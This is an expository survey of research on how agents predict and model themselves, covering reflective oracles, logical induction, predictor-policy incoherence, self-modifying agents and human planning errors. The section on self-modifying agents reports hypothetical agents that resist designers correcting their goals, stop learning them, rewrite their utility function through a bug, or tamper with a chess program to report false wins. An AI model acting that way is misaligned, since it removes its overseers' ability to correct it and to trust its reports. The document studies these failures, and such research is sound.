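In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) uses the contrarian to prove a theorem about how long prediction takes. He treats each decision-maker as a program that receives a problem and answers yes or no. Some programs never answer, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can always determine whether a program will stop. Lloyd's first result follows from this *halting problem* and states that no general method can always determine whether a decision-maker will reach a decision.

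Real decisions usually have deadlines, so Lloyd's second result counts silence after a time limit $T$ as a no. Suppose that every program has a number, every problem has a number, and a table lists all the answers. It might begin like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | yes | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Program 3 | no | yes | yes |

Now suppose that a general forecaster could work out any entry within the time limit. A contrarian program could use it to look up program 1's answer to problem 1, program 2's answer to problem 2, and so on, and always give the opposite. Its answers would begin no, yes, no. Since it too would finish in time, it would have its own row in the table, say row 57. Its answer to problem 57 would have to be the opposite of itself. This is impossible, so a general forecaster must sometimes take longer than $T$.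 But it need not take forever. Lloyd notes that a program can compute the contrarian's answers in time proportional to $T^2$.

Lloyd concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself". This is right for a method that has to work for every program, but many particular decisions can be predicted with less computation than it takes to make them. A program that counts to a billion and then always says yes can be predicted without counting. Lloyd describes how he would study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order.

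The theorem is also about steps of computation, not seconds. Suppose a decision takes 1,000 steps and simulating it takes 3,000. A computer ten times as fast as the decision-maker will finish the simulation in less than a third of the time the decision takes. Lloyd accepts that an outsider may know a decision before the person making it does.

Lloyd uses these results to explain why people feel free even if their brains are deterministic. People generally can't know what they will decide until they have deliberated or gone through something equally long. He proposes a test with four questions. Am I a decision-maker? Do I reason in a way that a computer could simulate? Can I at least partly model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my decisions beforehand? Anyone or anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free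 will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might pass.

This may explain why a decision seems open before someone makes it, but it explains less about why the decision seems up to them. A gambler can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but doesn't feel free to choose where it lands. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases for a general method, whereas people feel free even when their choices are predictable, such as when they order the same lunch every week.

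### How long predictions stay accurate

An agent that can't always predict its actions might at least want to know how far to trust its predictions. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the time by which an initial error ε exceeds a tolerance δ as

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon},$$

where λ is the growth rate and $C$ is a constant. If λ is 1 per day, $C$ is 1 and the tolerance is a thousand times the initial error, a forecast fails within 6.9 days. Ganguly claims that an agent cannot in general compute how long its own predictions will stay accurate in such systems.

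The proof sketch doesn't establish this. It relates the question to the halting problem, but doesn't show how a method for finding the time limit could reveal whether a program stops. The formula guarantees that the forecast fails within a known period, whereas the halting problem is hard because there is no such limit on how long a program might run before stopping. The sketch also relies on Gödel's second theorem, which says that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency, but such a system may still be able to prove how fast a forecasting error grows. Ganguly also argues that because there are infinitely many possible agents, at least one must face a true statement of this kind that it can't prove. But infinitely many cases don't guarantee an exception, just as having infinitely many even numbers doesn't mean that one of them is odd.

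It is easy to prove a related claim, that no method can always compute how long an agent's predictions will hold. Suppose an agent always predicts that a screen will stay dark, and the screen lights up if a certain program stops. A method that could always compute how long such predictions would hold could solve the halting problem, which no method can do. This example doesn't support Ganguly's claim, because it involves no chaos. An agent can still estimate how long its forecasts last from its past forecasts, as weather forecasters do.

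### Forecasts that survive being read

The contrarian defeats any definite forecast, but it can't always defeat a probabilistic one. Suppose a runner hears a forecast that they will train on a fraction $p$ of days, and then trains on $0.9-0.5p$ of them. If the forecast is 30%, they train on 75% of days, and if it is 90%, they train on 45%. But if the forecast is 60%, they train on 60% of days. This forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that it remains true after the runner reacts to it. There is always at least one fixed point if the reaction changes gradually with the forecast.

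A stricter contrarian might act whenever the forecast is below 50% and refuse whenever it is 50% or more. Its probability of acting drops from 100% to 0% at that threshold, so no forecast is right. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how to restore the fixed point by letting the source of the forecast answer at random exactly where the drop occurs.

In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that tries to predict the other by running the other's program, both go on simulating forever. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because it could not generally predict programs that used the device.

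A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A question consists of a program $M$, which outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold $p$. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. If $O(M,p)$ is the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the oracle must satisfy

$$\Pr(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0.$$

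If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Each answer is independent of the others, even if a program repeats a query.

Now let $M$ be a contrarian that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite:

$$M=1-O(M,\tfrac12).$$

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

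- If $x$ is above one half, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make $x$ equal to 0.
- If $x$ is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make $x$ equal to 1.
- If $x$ is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

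Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question yes with probability one half. That probability depends on the threshold in the question. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, and the contrarian would output 1 with probability 0.3.

A program can use the oracle to estimate its own probabilities by asking about one threshold after another, halving the range each time. Ten questions narrow a probability down to within about 0.001. But when the oracle answers at random, the program can't predict the answer. It can therefore have an accurate model of how likely it is to output 1 and still be unable to predict what it will output this time.

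Some programs have several fixed points. For example, the program that outputs the oracle's answer about itself, $M=O(M,\tfrac12)$, is consistent with a probability of 0, one half or 1. Different reflective oracles can assign it different probabilities, and the program's text doesn't determine which is right. The rewired light-bulb box also has more than one fixed point, since either forecast comes true.

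### Why a reflective oracle exists

The contrarian is only one program, but an oracle has to give consistent answers about all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues treat this as one very large fixed-point problem in their proof.

1. Take any assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers and the programs' outputs. It need not be consistent.
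2. Update the probability for each program by following one step of its computation. If the step is a coin flip or a question to the oracle, average over the possible results.
3. Update the oracle's answers. Each answer becomes a certain yes if the program's assigned probability is above the threshold and a certain no if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability of yes is allowed.
4. Look for an assignment that is among its own permitted updates. Its answers give a reflective oracle.

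A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists. For the contrarian, a graph illustrates the proof by plotting the required probability of a yes against the assumed probability. The required probability is 1 when the assumed probability is below one half and 0 when it is above. At exactly one half, the oracle can randomise and any answer is allowed, so a vertical segment joins the two parts of the graph and crosses the diagonal line where the two probabilities are equal. Without randomisation, the graph would jump over the diagonal.

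The general proof doesn't construct the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers by solving a game when there is a finite set of questions about programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times. They also show that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, each agent shows heads half the time.

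If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, a reflective oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues dislike this arbitrary choice because it can influence an agent's predictions for reasons unrelated to the simplicity of the competing hypotheses. Their *reflective universal inductor* avoids it by answering questions only about the predictions of a mixture of all the programs, but each program must fix the number of questions it may ask before producing the next digit. Agents built this way can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while a reflective oracle also supports planning without a limit.

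### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian agent learns to predict others if its initial beliefs give positive probability to what they actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a *grain of truth* in 1993. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of agents who believe the others' strategies come from that class.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. If a player expects the other to defect first in round ten, the best response may be to defect in round nine, and that strategy is also in the class. This example works only for one known game.

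Larger classes of programs tend to leave out the programs that compute the best responses to them. Suppose every player considers all programs that run for up to 1,000 steps. A player may need far more than 1,000 steps to work out the best response to all of them, in which case the other players don't consider that player's program. Raising the limit for everyone also makes the best response take longer to compute.

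*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why extra computing power doesn't solve this problem for predictors either. The best predictor for all computable processes is not computable. An ordinary oracle makes it possible to compute that predictor's forecasts, but programs with the oracle can also produce new processes, and the best predictor for those can't be computed even with the oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class of processes it predicts.

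A predictor whose hypotheses can consult an oracle about the predictor itself can learn some patterns that ordinary predictors may miss. In one of Kusum's examples, every digit in an even position repeats the digit before it, while the digits in odd positions may follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which weighs all programs by their length, can fail to learn this pattern. With the oracle, one hypothesis can apply the rule to the even positions and copy the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. If that hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor can give the correct digit in an even position a probability of 50% or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence is.

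In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor solve the grain of truth problem with the class of all strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can follow. This class includes every strategy that an ordinary computer can follow, and a best response to any environment that a program can compute with the same oracle. If players know the repeated game they are playing and start with suitable beliefs over this class, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

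Earlier results had suggested that no rich class could do this. One assumes that for every random strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one whose actions the random strategy always has a reasonable chance of taking. The new class breaks this assumption because it contains a contrarian strategy, which picks a different program at each step and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts that program will do. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore eventually takes an action that the contrarian would never take.

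The class also contains a version of Self-AIXI, the agent that replaces planning with self-prediction, and a self-model that gives positive weight to this agent's actual policy. An agent can therefore have a consistent model of itself even while using that model to choose its actions.

### Why this is not a practical method

Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but there may be no way to tell how close each guess is. For example, a program can guess that another program will never stop, and change its guess if the other program does stop. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but there is no general way to tell whether a guess of "never" is final. An agent that used such guesses to model itself would have the same problem, and might have to act on a probability long before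 it becomes accurate.

Adding a time limit doesn't remove this difficulty. The forum discussion *World-models containing self-models* describes an agent that tests every hypothesis up to $l$ bits long for up to $t$ steps each. The agent needs about $2^l t$ steps, but a hypothesis about the agent has only $t$ steps to predict the agent's actions. If $l$ is 20, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the agent's computation. A reflective oracle gives a weak program access to the probabilities of a much stronger one, but no similar device is known for ordinary computers.

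Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor add that their results for several players require every player to use the same oracle, which is hard to justify for people or programs that developed separately. It is more reasonable for a single agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings.

An agent can learn an approximate self-model without solving any of these problems. The same forum discussion describes an agent with an action that gives a fairly large reward but forces it to do nothing for the rest of the task. If the agent has learned only how the world responds to each action, it will plan as if it could still choose freely afterwards, and so overrate this action. The proposed fix is a second model, trained on how one situation usually leads to the next. Because those transitions reflect the agent's actual behaviour, this model can learn that nothing good follows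 the action. But as another contributor objects, this model can't use facts about the agent's program to predict behaviour that the agent hasn't yet shown.

### Learning to forecast one's own beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that an ordinary computer can run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the method's own probabilities. It revises these probabilities at each step. The method can leave a remote digit of π uncertain, as in Savage's betting example, because its probabilities don't have to reflect everything that follows from the information it has.

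The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 60% is a price of 60 cents. A *logical inductor* sets its prices so that no trader using an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If it kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for each new digit, a trader could sell a share every time and gain 20 cents on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

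The same reasoning applies to a contrarian statement. Suppose there is a new statement each day, "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price were 40 cents, the statement would be true, and a trader who bought a share would gain 60 cents. If the price were 60 cents, it would be false, and a trader who sold a share would gain 60 cents. Over time, the prices approach 50 cents.

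Traders can't exploit the tiny differences that remain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader can't jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. This has much the same effect as randomisation in a reflective oracle, because it removes the jump that would rule out a fixed point.

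A logical inductor also learns to forecast its later beliefs. If it expects tomorrow's price of a statement to be 80 or 40 cents with equal probability, today's price should be about 60 cents. It learns to trust these beliefs as well. Supposing it will later consider a statement more than 70% likely, it should consider the statement at least about 70% likely now.

This trust must allow for some imprecision. Consider the statement "tomorrow's price of this statement will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that tomorrow's price will be 50 cents or more, the statement is false, so the inductor should not trust that price at all. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one. The inductor can then rely on its later beliefs without treating them as exactly known.

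These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are weak, so the inductor may be badly wrong about itself at any given time. It also uses its computing time inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about, so it can't replace metareasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A planner would also need to know how it will act on its later beliefs. For example, a student may correctly expect to believe next week that revising is worthwhile, and still not know whether they will revise.

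## What a mistaken self-model costs

An agent that can't predict its later choices accurately still has to plan using some estimate of them. If the estimate is too optimistic, the agent starts things it won't finish, like the planner who takes the risky 10 in the earlier example. If it is too pessimistic, the agent avoids plans it could have carried out. An AI model can make the pessimistic mistake even when all its predictions about its training data are correct.

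### The three-card game

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a card game. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds score 1. If the first card is a heart, the player scores 1 with probability one half, whatever the later cards are. Any other sequence scores 0, so the best play is three diamonds.

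Suppose a model learns to predict players who choose every card at random. To turn it into an agent, a developer tells the model that the game ended in a win and lets it predict the cards one by one. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has a probability of 1/4. One who starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the share of winners who started with a diamond is

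$$\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac14}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\frac13.$$

The model therefore starts with a diamond only one time in three. When it does, it always plays two more diamonds, because every winner who began that way did so. A first diamond is worth 1 to this agent, although it was worth only 1/4 to the random players. The agent's average payoff is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, but it would be 1 if the agent always started with a diamond.

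Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. A follow-up paper, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025), explains that it arises because the model favours first cards that lead to a win if a random player chooses the rest, when it should favour those that lead to a win if the model itself chooses the rest.

A larger model or more records of random games would not help, since 1/3 is the right answer for random players. Longer plans make the problem worse. If the game took ten diamonds to win instead of three, the model would start with a diamond only once in 257 games.

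The loss also depends on whether the mistake affects the options differently. The model's estimate is 3/4 too low for a first diamond but correct for a first heart. If both estimates had been too low by the same amount, an agent that picked the higher one would have chosen the same card as it would with correct estimates. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, in which a model values an action using the predictions it will make after an update, and those predictions conflict with its present ones. Such a conflict may affect a decision, but finding one doesn't show by how much.

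### Retraining on its own play

The remedy that Douglas and colleagues study is to let the model play, retrain it on its own games, and again ask it to predict the cards of a winner. Let $p$ be its chance of starting with a diamond. From now on, a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so the new chance is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This doubles the odds of a diamond each time.

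| Model | Chance of a diamond first | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 0.38 |
| Model asked to predict a winner | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 0.90 |
| Retrained four times | 8/9 | 0.94 |

The chance approaches 1. After the first step, the model is less likely than the random players to start with the right card, but its payoff still rises because its later cards improve.

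Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in any task with finitely many situations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a reward only at the end. The proof works backwards from the last step, where each round of retraining multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their success rates. Once the last choices are good, the estimates for the choices before them become accurate, and so on back to the first. Progress can be slow when the success rates are similar. With rates of 90% and 80%, twenty rounds raise the odds of choosing the better action from even to only about 10.5 to 1.

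The theorem also requires the original policy to give every action a nonzero probability. Suppose the model always played its more likely first card instead of choosing at random in proportion to its predictions. It would always start with a heart, its new training games would contain no diamonds, and its payoff would stay at 1/2 forever. Limited data can have the same effect. In 1,000 random games of the ten-card version, there is a 38% chance that nobody plays ten diamonds.

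Karwowski and Douglas show that the average payoff never falls from one round to the next. They also prove that in tasks where each action has a definite result, retraining has the same effect as asking the original model for something harder. In the card game, five rounds (counting the first) are equivalent to asking for a sequence of cards that would win five times in a row. A random player has a 1/8 chance of playing three diamonds, which always win, and a 1/2 chance of starting with a heart. Sequences that start with a heart win five times in a row with probability 1/32. The odds of three diamonds against a heart start are therefore 1/8 to 1/64, or 8 to 1, as in the last row of the table. A developer can get a similar effect without retraining by generating many attempts and keeping the best, but this takes extra computation at every decision.

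### Experiments with small models

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on noughts and crosses. They trained a small neural network on all 255,168 possible games, told it to predict a winner, and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw one half. They retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the experiment four times. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. When the model moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although the model had moved first in all the retraining games.

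Measured incoherence fell after the first retraining but rose again after the second. When the model moved first, incoherence ended slightly higher than it started. The theorem guarantees coherence only in the limit, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it's unclear how much of the better play came from a better self-model, since extra practice against the same weak opponent could also have helped.

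A second experiment concerned what a model infers from its own past actions. Suppose expert traders buy a share only when they know it will rise. A model trained on their trades, but not on what they knew, will learn that a profit follows every purchase. If it then buys at random, it will still predict a profit, because it treats its own purchase as evidence that the buyer knew the share would rise. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a language model may do something similar when it guesses the author of a paper and then treats the guess as fact.

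To test for such delusions, they trained a model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and the other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model came to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches. Retraining it on its own attempts cut the measured error in this expectation from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Correcting a false belief about oneself therefore doesn't always increase reward much.

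Karwowski and Douglas later ran tests on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. Over four rounds of retraining, higher payoffs went with lower incoherence, with an average correlation of 0.978. Any two quantities that improve steadily over a few rounds will be strongly correlated, so a comparison across problems is more informative. Incoherence tended to be higher on problems where planning around a random later self led to more wrong choices, but the correlation was only 0.395.

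These tests did not involve trained sequence models, and Karwowski and Douglas suggest chess as a next step. Full-scale language models are harder to study because nobody can calculate the right answers exactly. Developers usually train AI assistants further on their own outputs, which should reduce this kind of incoherence if the theory carries over.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The card-playing model has a wrong picture of a later self that it can't change. An agent that can rewrite its own program also chooses what its later self will be like. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an idealised agent that can do this at every step. It picks an action $a$ together with the policy π′ that it will follow from the next step on. One way to value this pair is

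$$Q(h,a,\pi')=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid h,a)\bigl[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\,\bigr],$$

where $e$ is the agent's next observation, ρ is its beliefs about the environment, and $u$ is its present utility function, which it also uses to calculate $V^{\pi'}$. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that maximises this value *realistic*. It predicts how its changed self will act, but judges the results by its present goals.

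In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest value. Suppose γ = 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10, and the agent expects 6 from playing chess as it does now. If it makes the change, it will have no reason to play well, and its games will be worth only 1 by its original utility function.

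| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act by | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its new goal | its present policy | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | its new policy | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to play just as well afterwards, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

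Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goal. Adopting a policy that would do worse in some situation that could arise would have a lower value, so an optimal agent would not choose it. The agent may still adopt a policy that acts badly in situations that will never arise.

This guarantee protects the original goal even if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct its utility function. If they had built it to learn its goals gradually, it might rewrite itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers the reward it expects. The theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins.

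### Small errors that grow

A bounded agent can't meet the condition of perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens when a realistic agent falls slightly short. Suppose that its initial plan is worth at most ε less than the best one. They prove that the expected loss from self-modification, measured at step $t$, can be as large as

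$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1 at the first step but can reach about 1 by step 23 and its maximum of 10 by step 45.

Discounting lets the loss grow. Suppose an agent can earn 1 at every step, but adopts a series of programs that earn 1 for 44 steps and nothing afterward. At the start, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1, so the plan is within the permitted error. Measured from step 45, however, the agent loses everything it could still earn. Serious losses can also go unnoticed because they are unlikely. A change that has a 1% chance of ruining the agent reduces its discounted earnings by at most 0.1 on average.

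The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves comes partly from the assumptions. Tětek and colleagues assume that a fixed program stays within ε of the best in every later situation. A self-modifying agent has this guarantee only for its first program, which may have been replaced by step 45. If a fixed program were nearly optimal only as judged from the first step, its performance could also collapse later.

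They compare this with three kinds of imperfection in an agent that optimises perfectly but has inaccurate knowledge.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Upper limit on the loss | Can it grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices slightly worse than the best | 0.1 in total value | 0.1 at first, later 10 out of 10 | Yes, exponentially |
| Inaccurate utility function | 0.01 per step | 0.2 out of 10 | No |
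| Inaccurate beliefs about the environment | 1 percentage point per step | 1.7 out of 10 | No |
| Excessive discounting | γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 | about 87 out of 100 | No |

The last three losses don't grow, because the agent never adopts a successor that looks worse by its own estimates. Its successors keep making the same mistake.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large, as the last row shows. Suppose an agent can earn either 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the correct discount of 0.99, the options are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

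If an agent has several imperfections and one of them is imperfect optimisation, its loss can grow exponentially over time, though more slowly if the agent is more patient. An error of 1% of the highest possible value can become a total loss in about 45 steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and in about 460 steps with γ = 0.99.

These worst cases assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. Someone who cares as little about step 45 as the discount implies has lost only 0.1. The result matters to a designer who cares about the distant future and added the discount only to make planning manageable. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. That knowledge might not help, since the agent's reasoning about its errors could contain the same errors.

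### What more computing power is worth

Hibbard (2015) proves in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an ideal agent with enough computing power will never modify its policy if it accepts only strict improvements. A bounded agent may have good reasons to change, because more memory or a faster processor could improve its choices. To judge whether an upgrade is worthwhile, it would have to know what it would do with the extra power, but it can't simulate its faster self in time with its present power.

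Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes that the agent learn from its own record instead. For each past action, taken at step $i$, it calculates a value from the utility it has received up to the present step $t$:

$$v_i=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j).$$

The fraction in front corrects for short records. With γ = 0.9, a steady utility of 1 gives a value of 10 whether the record covers five steps or fifty. The agent learns to predict these values from its history and actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It doesn't search beyond the next action, so it doesn't have to assume anything about what program it will be running later.

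Hibbard compares this to forecasting a chess program's strength from how many moves it looks ahead. If the program's rating rose by about 60 points each of the last three times its designer made it search one move deeper, the designer can estimate the gain from another move before building the new version. The estimate may be too high if the gains are starting to shrink.

Learning from the record takes time. Suppose an upgrade brings no utility for the five steps it takes to install, and then 1 at every step. The upgrade's recorded value is 0 after five steps and about 5.9 after fifty. An agent that has never upgraded has no such record. Hibbard's book therefore adds a training stage in which the designers force the agent to improve itself and expose it to damage, so that it learns how these events affect its later results.

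The agent can also learn that it is losing reward because it is predictable. In simulations of matching pennies, Hibbard gave two programs tables for predicting each other's choices. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost, and under a wide range of settings one program ended up with all the memory. A player that chooses at random wins half the time, however much memory its opponent has. Hibbard gives the self-modelling agent the option of choosing at random, which it can learn to prefer if its record shows that its deliberate choices keep losing.

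### Testing a changed self

An agent may be able to test a modified copy of itself instead of predicting how the copy will perform. Some current AI agents rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when such an agent should keep a change. A change made to fix failed tasks may break others that used to succeed.

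Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a change raises its average score on those by 0.2. This adds 0.06 to its overall score. If scores on the other 70% move up or down by 0.05 on average, this lowers the overall score by at most 0.035, so the net gain is at least 0.025. Cai and colleagues approve a change only if the gain also exceeds the possible error from testing on a limited sample. They prove that, with high probability, the gains approved under this rule add up over many changes.

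The rule becomes too strict as the agent gets better. For example, say the agent fails 10% of its tasks, the permitted change on the rest is 0.05, and the testing errors add up to 0.02. The rule then can't approve anything once the average score reaches 1 − (0.9 × 0.05) − 0.02 = 0.935. A rule that directly measures the losses from each proposed change can still approve changes above that score, but confirming ever smaller gains may take more and more tests.

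Good results on existing data can also mislead an agent that keeps expanding the range of models it can fit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sorts points into two groups with a polynomial, and makes the polynomial more complex whenever this seems to help. The agent risks overfitting, because a polynomial of degree nine can perfectly sort any ten distinct points on a line, even if their labels are random. The paper proves that such changes can make a learnable task unlearnable if complexity has no limit. It proposes requiring a clear improvement on separate data and capping complexity according to the amount of data available.

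A test also shows only what happens while it runs, so the program that works for 44 steps and then stops would pass any 40-step test. A change can improve an agent's results on every current task and still do harm later. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first change succeeds but leaves the improved agent unable to produce another that meets the standard.

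## How well people and AI models predict themselves

The harm a mistaken self-model does depends partly on how large its errors are. Researchers measure these errors by asking people or AI models to predict what they will do, or how well, and comparing the predictions with what happens.

### When people expect to finish

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 34 days, but they took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged only 49 days.

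Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named this tendency the *planning fallacy* in 1979. People expect to finish sooner than they do, even when they know similar projects of theirs ran late. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, the students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned earlier projects.

Remembering the past was not enough to correct the error. In another of the experiments, 29% of students who made an ordinary prediction finished an assignment by the time they had predicted. This rose to 38% among students who first recalled similar assignments, and to 60% among those who also had to describe how the current assignment might go as the earlier ones had. People may know that they have often finished late and still treat each past delay as a special case.

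People often make the opposite error on short tasks and overestimate how long they will take, according to *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of studies of time estimates. Someone who is unsure how long a task takes may guess near the middle of the usual range, which is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. A thesis is a long task, so this could explain part of the students' error even if they weren't optimistic. It doesn't as easily explain why their worst-case estimates were too low.

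### Gym visits and unpleasant work

Going to the gym is more a matter of choice than finishing a thesis on time, which illness or a broken computer can delay. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit. Ten-visit passes would have cost $10 a visit and saved them about $600 each over their membership.

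At these prices, the monthly contract pays off from about seven visits a month. In a separate survey, gym users expected to go 9.5 times a month on average, so the monthly contract would have been the right choice for many of them if their forecasts had been correct. Contract choice alone doesn't prove that members overestimated their attendance, because a member might prefer a flat fee as an encouragement to go. But members also typically let more than two full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, which a wish for encouragement doesn't explain. Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, asked for forecasts directly, with money at stake, and people again predicted far more visits than they made.

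Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin tested the forecasts more directly in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later date. They also predicted what they would choose when that date came. Participants agreed to less work when they had to do it at once, which economists call *present bias*. Augenblick and Rabin estimated β, the weight people give to later costs and benefits compared with immediate ones, at about 0.83, so a task due today felt about 1.2 times as bad as the same task next week.

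Participants' predictions implied a β of about 1, which means they expected to be as willing to work on the day as they were in advance. If they had foreseen their present bias, their predictions would have implied a β of about 0.83, as their actual choices did. On average, they were almost entirely unaware of this bias.

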